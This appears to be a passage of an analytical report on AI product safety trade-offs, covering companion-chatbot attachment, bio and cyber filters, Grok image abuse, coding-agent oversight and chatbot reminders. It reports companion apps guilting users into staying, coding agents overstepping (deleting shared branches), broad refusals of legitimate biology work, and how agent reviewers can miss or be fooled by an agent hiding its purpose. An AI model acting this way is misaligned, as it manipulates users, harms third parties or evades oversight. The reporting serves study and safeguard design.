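The argument for a core-value conflict depends on users valuing the feature. In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. A company that relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

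Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of each week grew by about 2 points a week, and it grew faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. But the increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than greater attachment.

Over the month, for 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, the pattern associated with dependence. Giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one led to one extra case for every 23 people. There was one extra case for every 11 people when warm chatbots on emotional topics were compared with cold ones on politics. The researchers classified participants only by whether each measure went up or down, so these cases include people who barely changed.

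These results weaken the assumption that attraction shows value, but they don't disprove it. The 4-point preference lasted a month, and people enjoy many things, such as novels and football, without scoring higher on a wellbeing questionnaire. The participants were also paid members of the public, and people who seek out a simulated partner may tire of one much more slowly.

The dose results also show where reducing attachment would conflict with pleasing users. Lowering the dose from +1 to +0.5 would make users like the model more but also become more attached to it, so a company has a commercial reason to stop at +0.5, where attachment is strongest. Below +0.5, liking and attachment fall together. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at a dose of 0.28, with a rising trend since 2023. A developer who wanted less attachment than that would have to give up some appeal,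 though less than first impressions suggest, and apparently no helpfulness. The trial did not show that this much attachment harms people, so the case for giving up that appeal depends on other evidence.

### Relief from loneliness, and its limits

The benefits of AI companions are clearest in the short term. In experiments that De Freitas helped run, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week, each day's conversation brought relief again, but the effect did not build up.

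Users themselves report more dramatic benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. No one can know what would have happened to them without it, but anyone proposing to make such apps colder should take these accounts seriously.

Longer randomised trials are less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which its researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and 2% among those who used the chatbot, which did no better than journaling. The chatbot did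 reduce negative moods.

The chatbot also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need the chance to give support. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people, so a companion might help isolated older adults more.

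In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used Replika or played word games for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and in a follow-up a month later the word games proved more habit-forming, according to De Freitas. In a six-week trial of a wellness-oriented companion, which De Freitas co-wrote, college students who used the app became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those without it. The companions' design may explain part of the difference between the two results.

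Most of the evidence of harm comes from studies that followed people who had chosen to use companions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The links were weak. Being one standard deviation more involved than average predicted wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced in-person contact. The study measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same follow-up, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends.

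*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a larger study, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more. Dunigan Folk, a co-author, told 404 Media that the effects were small and warned against calling them a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be driving both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

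Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or companion app use came first, but they can't rule out a separate cause of both, such as a divorce that could make someone lonelier and lead them to the app. Random assignment can, because divorced people are about equally likely to end up in each group. So far, the randomised trials have lasted weeks and mostly recruited people who had not sought out a companion, while the year-long studies follow real users without assigning anyone. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concludes that researchers have documented dependency and reduced human contact in some groups of users but have not yet measured them as causal effects across the population.

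Researchers could learn more about companion apps by paying a randomly chosen group of committed users to take a break. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* did this with ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used AI mostly for productivity. The group that gave up AI for two weeks was still less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after resuming use. Participants said they had asked other people for help that they would otherwise have got from AI. If so, a chatbot can reduce human contact even when users aren't attached to it, and making companions less affectionate would not solve that problem.

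### Chatbots that won't let users leave

Some companion apps also make it hard to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something.

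The audit found clingy replies in five of the six apps. They made up 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no advertisements or paid extras at the time. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed the clingy replies or their models learned them in training, but a company could remove them in either case.

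To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
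|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, and the paper reports increases of up to 14 times. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In a follow-up experiment, people who were told that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than that group did. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's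 feelings.

These tactics are dark patterns, and an app can remove them while keeping the rest of the companion. The "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests that it relies on curiosity and doesn't need a bond. Flourish is a companion that works without such replies. De Freitas (2026) recommends keeping features that support a secure attachment, such as constant availability and empathy, and removing guilt appeals and simulated distress. A user who has asked for a jealous lover in a story might miss the drama, but the app could still stop playing the role when the user wants to leave.

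Guilt may have a stronger effect in real use than in these experiments, where it did not explain why participants stayed. They had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. De Freitas suggests that a chatbot that seems to suffer makes people want to look after it, and that older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially susceptible. If that is right, they have more to gain than most from a companion that says goodnight without trying to keep them talking.

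Customers will not necessarily force companies to make this change. Replies that used guilt or restraint made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, so a company that tracks cancellations has some reason to remove them. But replies that promised "one more thing" kept people talking longest and had no measurable effect on their inclination to quit or to warn others.

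## Features that put other people at risk

People who keep using a companion app that pressures them to stay at least get company along with the harm. But when a stranger uses an image editor to "undress" a woman in a photograph, she gets nothing from the product and never agreed to its terms. The user's consent doesn't justify harm to someone else, and a user who fully understands a risk may still be happy to impose it on others.

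When a feature puts other people at risk, the company can offer verified access, which means giving a risky capability only to people whose identity or purpose it has checked. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question, but the company can partly tell them apart by checking details such as their employer and professional record. It can then serve the people it has verified without weakening the feature. This is harder with a companion product, because a lonely widower and a teenager want the same warmth from it and the company can't easily tell which of them will come to depend on it.

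Restricting a feature to certain users works only if the danger depends on who is asking. Sexualised pictures of real people do the same harm whoever makes them, and a software agent can wreck a colleague's work while acting for a well-meaning user. In those cases the company has to restrict which pictures can be made or which actions the agent can take.

### Filters on biology and computer security

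Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and promoted it as a tool for drug discovery. But pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the product sent many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier, weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Its assessments had found that the model outperformed experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a weapon.

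Legitimate and dangerous biology often involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Many AI researchers objected to the launch limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose cutting-edge models for work "in an under the table fashion", according to Fortune (2026). Part of his complaint is about secrecy, which a company can avoid by announcing its limits clearly. Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists therefore got a weaker model so that everyone else could have the new one sooner.

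In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should notice the difference most. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones (those that could serve harmless or harmful purposes). If so, most of the original diversions were errors, and fixing them reduced safety very little.

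The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Some of these diversions are errors, because the company deliberately set a safety margin that blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. A more accurate classifier could let those through, but it wouldn't settle whether to allow dual-use requests.

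Filters also use computing power. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which it described in 2025, screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the added expense and refusals limited the system's practical use.

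The second version adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It keeps costs down by checking in two stages. A program that needs very little compute reads the activations the model has already produced, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic reports that the new system is also harder to get around, so the improvement didn't come from loosening the filter.

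An average false refusal rate of one in 2,000 can still hide a serious problem for a few people. If, hypothetically, one harmless query in 1,000 came from a professional biologist and all the false refusals fell on those queries, the classifier would refuse half of biologists' harmless queries, and almost nobody else would notice. A company that wants to know how a filter affects legitimate users should measure refusals separately for the professions most likely to trigger it.

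### Who gets verified access

Verified access gives some of those professionals their tool back. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, loosens the security filters on its models in three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
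| What it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must confirm, among other things, that it does background checks and controls its own devices. It must also provide evidence of its work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been a registered business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews the highest tier with the US government.

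Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all tiers. By default it also keeps participants' data to look for misuse, which may put off a security firm with confidential clients. Approved organisations need separate permission to use the models for customer work, and they can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the models themselves.

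The programme excludes people on free plans, and its upper tiers exclude everyone who works alone. An independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that a flaw is real can get only Defense Access, however skilled and honest they are. A new firm without accreditation has to wait until it is a year old. These rules favour established institutions partly because institutions leave records that a company can check.

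Biologists have had to wait longer than security workers. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists in August 2026, it limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models. It had only just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme for its strongest models. That programme, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives professionals more permissive biology filters.

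OpenAI similarly admits selected institutions that already have service agreements with it to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges there that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Its security programme is much larger. In April 2026, OpenAI began extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and released a model that refuses fewer security tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

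Checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. A qualified employee can be dishonest, and a thief can take over an approved account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which describes access for businesses and security professionals, says the company does not expect identification and questions about purpose to prevent all misuse. These checks do make misuse easier to trace, which probably deters some people.

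A company can also give customers the results of a capability without letting them use it directly. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to use Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, to scan their own code for security flaws. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. The restriction doesn't conflict with the needs of a hospital that only wants its software repaired, but the service doesn't help a tester whose job is to try unexpected attacks.

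These measures don't protect outsiders for long if another developer offers the same ability without a filter. Anthropic describes its early, restricted release of Mythos as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reach attackers. On that view, verified access mainly delays attackers, and its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

### Grok and pictures of real people

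In early January 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. They had it put women in bikinis or sexual poses, and some of the pictures appeared to show children. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers found Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent.

Germany's media minister, Wolfram Weimer, called this the "industrialisation of sexual harassment", and the European Commission called the images illegal, as Republic World's *Elon Musk's X Limits Grok Image Generation to Paid Users After Backlash* reports. British ministers warned X that it could face heavy fines or a block, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*.

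On Friday 9 January, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Explicit pictures from Grok became noticeably rarer on X. But Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, reported that people could still edit images without paying the $8 fee. TechSpot noted that the separate Grok app also kept making images for free, although it didn't post them publicly.

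A paywall is a mitigation in a weak sense, because it can make a harm rarer by shutting out people who would do something cruel on a whim but wouldn't pay to do it. It also gives X the name and card details of everyone who uses the feature. According to TechSpot, the presumption behind the change is that people the company can identify will behave themselves.

Paying for a subscription shows that someone has a working card, not that the woman in the photograph agreed. The people most determined to humiliate someone are also among the most likely to pay, and the company then earns money from them. Card details deter abuse only if somebody acts on them, which may first require the victim to discover the picture and report it. She may never find out about it if it stays in a private app or a group chat.

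The paywall and verified access both reduce the number of users and record who they are, but verified access, as in Anthropic's security programme, also checks whether people have a legitimate use for a dangerous tool. No profession requires undressing strangers without their consent, so even a perfect identity check would not have addressed the problem.

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced restrictions on the pictures themselves on Wednesday 14 January. Its safety team said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. X also kept the account's paywall as an extra layer of protection. The European Commission said it would carefully assess whether the changes protected people.

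If the measures worked as X described them, they took away very little that a legitimate customer wanted. People could still change the background of a holiday photo, restore an old portrait or put a politician in a spacesuit. The measures would block a few honest uses, such as a shop showing its swimwear on a model who has agreed. A consent check could help the shop, as it could help honest customers of voice cloning.

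Some subscribers may have chosen Grok because it would sexualise pictures of real people, and for them the restriction removes the core feature. But a fair weighing of harms and benefits need not count this as a loss, because they valued the violation itself. Erotic pictures of invented adults are different, because they have willing customers and depict no real person who could be a victim. A company can treat these as a separate product, provided its filter can distinguish an invented adult from a real person or a child.

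### Agents that act without asking

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, run it and fix the errors. It does this by issuing commands to the computer, some of which can delete files or send data elsewhere. Customers want an agent that can finish a long job unsupervised. The same independence creates risk, often for people other than the customer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company. In one, a user asked its agent, Claude Code, to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent deleted copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. The users meant no harm, so checking their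 identity would not have helped.

The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. The safeguard therefore seems to conflict with the product, because an agent that asks about everything can't work alone.

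People also stop reading the prompts that ask them to approve commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They seem to pay more attention to occasional questions about the purpose of the work.

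Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but a safeguard that misses about six in seven dangerous commands is still weak.

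Too many permission prompts can also drive people to switch the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks disabled. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI employees using the company's agent, Codex, had allowed it to run any command beginning with "python". That rule permits almost anything, because Python is a general-purpose programming language.

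A restricted workspace, or sandbox, reduces how often an agent must ask for permission. The agent can read files, edit one project folder and run programs within set limits, but the computer blocks changes elsewhere and connections to the internet. Because its mistakes can't spread far, the agent can work freely within these limits and needs permission only to go beyond them, for example to download a file. Restoring an earlier version of the project can undo much of the damage inside the folder.

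OpenAI combines a workspace with a second model that reviews requests to cross the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent stayed inside the workspace | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved a crossing | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

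The agent would have interrupted people 720 times with the workspace alone, but interrupted them only three times with the reviewer as well. People are much more likely to read three questions than 720. The proportions will vary with the work and with how each company sets up the workspace.

Companies disagree about how much to rely on a reviewing model. Zed, which makes a code editor, argues that nobody can yet trust agents to judge what a user would want, and that a workspace is the best way to constrain them. By default, its editor blocks network requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic argues that workspaces are safe but take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new ability and many useful tasks need the network. Its "auto mode" therefore uses a classifier to check risky actions, but not file reads or edits to the project.

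In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

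The classifier still involves a trade-off between interrupting users and missing dangers. In Anthropic's March tests, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The tests included only 52 real cases of overstepping, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

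Wrongly blocking an agent's action does less harm than wrongly blocking a chatbot's reply, because the agent can usually try another route without disturbing anyone. Designers can therefore block more strictly than they could if every block stopped the work. An agent with both a workspace and a reviewer can be more independent and safer than one whose user routinely approves its requests. Of the features examined so far, this is the clearest case of a redesign easing a conflict that had looked unavoidable.

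OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security. It checks only requests to cross the workspace boundary, and an agent hiding its purpose could make a request look innocent or do harm inside the workspace. A workspace also can't stop a user from publishing faulty code that the agent wrote there, which may harm customers who have never heard of the agent.

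How much auto mode improves safety depends on how closely a user checked the agent's actions before. Anthropic wrote in March that it substantially improved safety for people who had switched off all the checks, but arguably reduced it for those who carefully reviewed every action. When the company made auto mode the default on several plans in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer responsible for a hospital's database therefore still has to give up some of the agent's independence.

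## What reminders, limits and age checks achieve

A restricted workspace changes how a coding agent does its job, but companies that sell chatbots have mostly tried partial mitigations, which keep the core feature but limit it slightly. They remind users that the chatbot is software, suggest a break after a long session, pass worrying messages to a more careful model, or try to keep children away from features meant for adults. Most users barely notice these measures, which makes them easy to adopt but raises the question of whether they reduce the harm.

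### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

The simplest argument for reminders is that some users forget they are talking to a program. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, gave a subtler one for New York's rule, which requires a reminder every three hours. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores accepts that users know a companion is an AI, but he said they start treating it as a person anyway and that an interruption can stop the attachment from growing.

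Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute this in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, which draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen closeness. Being reminded that their one source of support isn't a person may also hurt someone who is isolated.

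In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo warned that a reminder might increase suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. The researchers cite one young person's final message expressing that wish. A single case can't show that reminders increase suicidal thoughts, but it is a good reason to test the wording before sending it to millions of people.

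There is good evidence that users already know the chatbot is artificial. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), most Replika users described real emotional depth while remaining aware of this. The argument that reminders make people confide more is weaker. Knowing that a chatbot is artificial explains why people open up to it, but they already know this without a reminder, so a reminder may not make them confide any more than before.

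The claim that reminders do nothing is also in tension with the claim that they hurt. If a reminder can cause distress by bringing a familiar fact to mind, it might also weaken an attachment in the same way, as Bores hopes.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent AI label on 1,500 British adults. Each participant exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for a government policy and had instructions to hide its persuasive aim. One group saw no label. Before the chat, a second group saw a card that identified the content as AI-generated. They also saw a banner that stayed on screen.

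Almost 98% of the second group remembered the label, but it made practically no difference. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. Any effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than about 5 points out of 100. The label probably made so little difference because 98 to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

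A third group saw the same label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, so telling people something they didn't already know roughly halved the effect. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder than the label-only group did.

A companion app could use this idea by telling users what its maker gains when they stay longer. That might work better than reminding them that the companion is software, although a result about political persuasion may not apply to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. A notice that worked would probably also make the companion seem colder, so it would again conflict with the app's core feature.

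Other researchers have attached warnings to particular replies. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension in which a second AI model reads each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude and flags problems such as overconfidence, flattery or a claim to have feelings. They gave it to 45 frequent chatbot users, with the warnings hidden for the first week and shown for the second.

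Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for a source after 10.8% of replies with visible warnings and 8.7% of those with hidden warnings, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rated 80% of the warnings about overconfidence as helpful, but 42% of those about humanlike talk.

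The warnings also made one participant more comfortable trusting replies that the tool had not flagged, which is dangerous if the tool misses things. The study had no comparison group, so some of the changes between the two weeks may have had other causes. Still, it suggests that people can learn about a risk without doing much about it.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that general disclaimers about AI errors did not substantially reduce trust. Some people read them as a sign of honesty, and one said the system's apparent awareness of its limits made the information more believable. People used to AI tools also seemed to skip warnings that always appeared in the same place.

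These experiments make it doubtful that a plain reminder achieves much. They provide little evidence on whether reminders do harm, because they didn't follow people with a strong attachment or measure distress. A better trial would randomly assign committed users of a companion app to reminders with different wording and timing, or to no reminders, and track their attachment and mood.

### Break reminders and time limits

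During a long session, ChatGPT may show a small window that reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The version OpenAI published when it announced the feature has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions leaving.

A break reminder is meant to interrupt a habit and give the user a moment to decide whether to continue. It fails if the user dismisses it without thinking or if the chatbot draws the user straight back. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their AI companions ended every turn with a question. When one man told his companion that it had cheered him up, it asked him to say more about how he was feeling. When another man was leaving for school, his companion asked to hear all about it that night. An occasional pop-up is unlikely to counteract an invitation in every message. A company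 that wants people to take breaks could start by having the chatbot let some conversations end.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists break reminders among the company's safety measures. It gives detailed results for the model's replies but none for the reminders, so it doesn't show whether they led anyone to take a break. Better evidence comes from gambling and social media, though it is indirect.

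Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, used to stop online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of about a month on Norsk Tipping's platform, with data on 23,234 players. The researchers randomly assigned some players to breaks of 5 or 15 minutes instead. Players with longer breaks tended to stay away longer once they were free to return, and they made more use of options such as a "logout" button.

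The breaks did not change how people gambled when they came back, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment found no effect on the amount wagered after a break. Once the operator returned everyone to 90-second breaks, little of the benefit remained, mainly among players who had been given many long breaks.

Even Norsk Tipping's shortest break is stronger than ChatGPT's reminder, because players can't dismiss it. The operator kept about 60% of players on the old system during the experiment because it was concerned about customer satisfaction, and evidently suspected that a break long enough to have an effect might annoy people.

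Messages that only inform gamblers have a poorer record. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, found mixed evidence in nine studies of generic pop-up messages, several of which showed no effect. In one study, gamblers who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but those who saw them while losing did not cut back. If chatbots are similar, reminders may work worst on people who keep chatting because they feel bad.

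TikTok credited its prompts with a 234% increase in the use of its screen-time tools, according to Axios' *TikTok expanding time limits on app* (2023). That could mean a rise from 1% of users to about 3%, or from 10% to a third. The increase doesn't show whether people spent less time in the app, which Axios said would be more useful to know.

In a lawsuit described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the state of Kentucky alleges that TikTok's own experiment found that time-limit prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. The complaint also alleges that one of the company's measures of success was better public trust through media coverage, and that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. If these allegations are accurate, the company was prepared to weaken a limit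 that reduced use too much.

Firmer limits are more promising. The American Psychiatric Association's *Taking a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots* describes research in which people who cut their social media use to 30 minutes a day did nearly as well as those who gave it up completely. A daily cap might achieve most of what a ban would, at least on social media.

For chatbots, the closest evidence is the two-week abstention experiment described earlier, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants, and participants received $40 a week to stay away from AI. Loneliness fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation more than in the comparison group, and the experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or wider wellbeing. A pop-up that users can dismiss is unlikely to do better on average. However,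 most of these participants used ChatGPT for work, and a block might do more for someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt limits based on minutes. People who had used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping, while people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had given up AI reported less use than the comparison group, but usage records from some participants showed no significant difference.

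Giving up AI did not measurably change how long people worked, though that doesn't show whether they got as much done. Another kind of limit slows down every message. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to do short writing tasks using six versions of a chatbot with built-in obstacles. One version made them draft their own answer before seeing the model's, and another hid the reply unless they held down four keys at once. All six took longer and felt like more work than an ordinary chatbot, but people felt the writing was more their own. A student might accept the extra work for that reason, but someone who wants company would mostly notice the effort.

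### Detecting distress and changing the reply

Reminders and limits treat every user alike. A system that detects distress tries to leave ordinary conversations alone and act only when someone seems to be in trouble. ChatGPT's router for sensitive messages works this way, and signs of acute distress are one of its triggers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October 2025 OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model so that it would recognise distress more often and guide people towards help. Later that month OpenAI published these figures:

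| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory replies in recent real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory replies to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
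| Automated score on hard cases, August's GPT-5 → October's | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

For suicide, the figure for users counts explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. Emotional reliance is measured separately and covers signs of an attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. One person can appear in more than one column. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* notes that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

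The falls of 65 to 80% are in OpenAI's own estimates of how often replies broke its rules. The falls of 39 to 52% come from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and the scores in the last row come from language models. The clinicians' figures are the most independent and the smallest, but they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, so they can't directly confirm the other results. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore means that the model follows OpenAI's rules closely, not that experts would approve of 97% of its replies.

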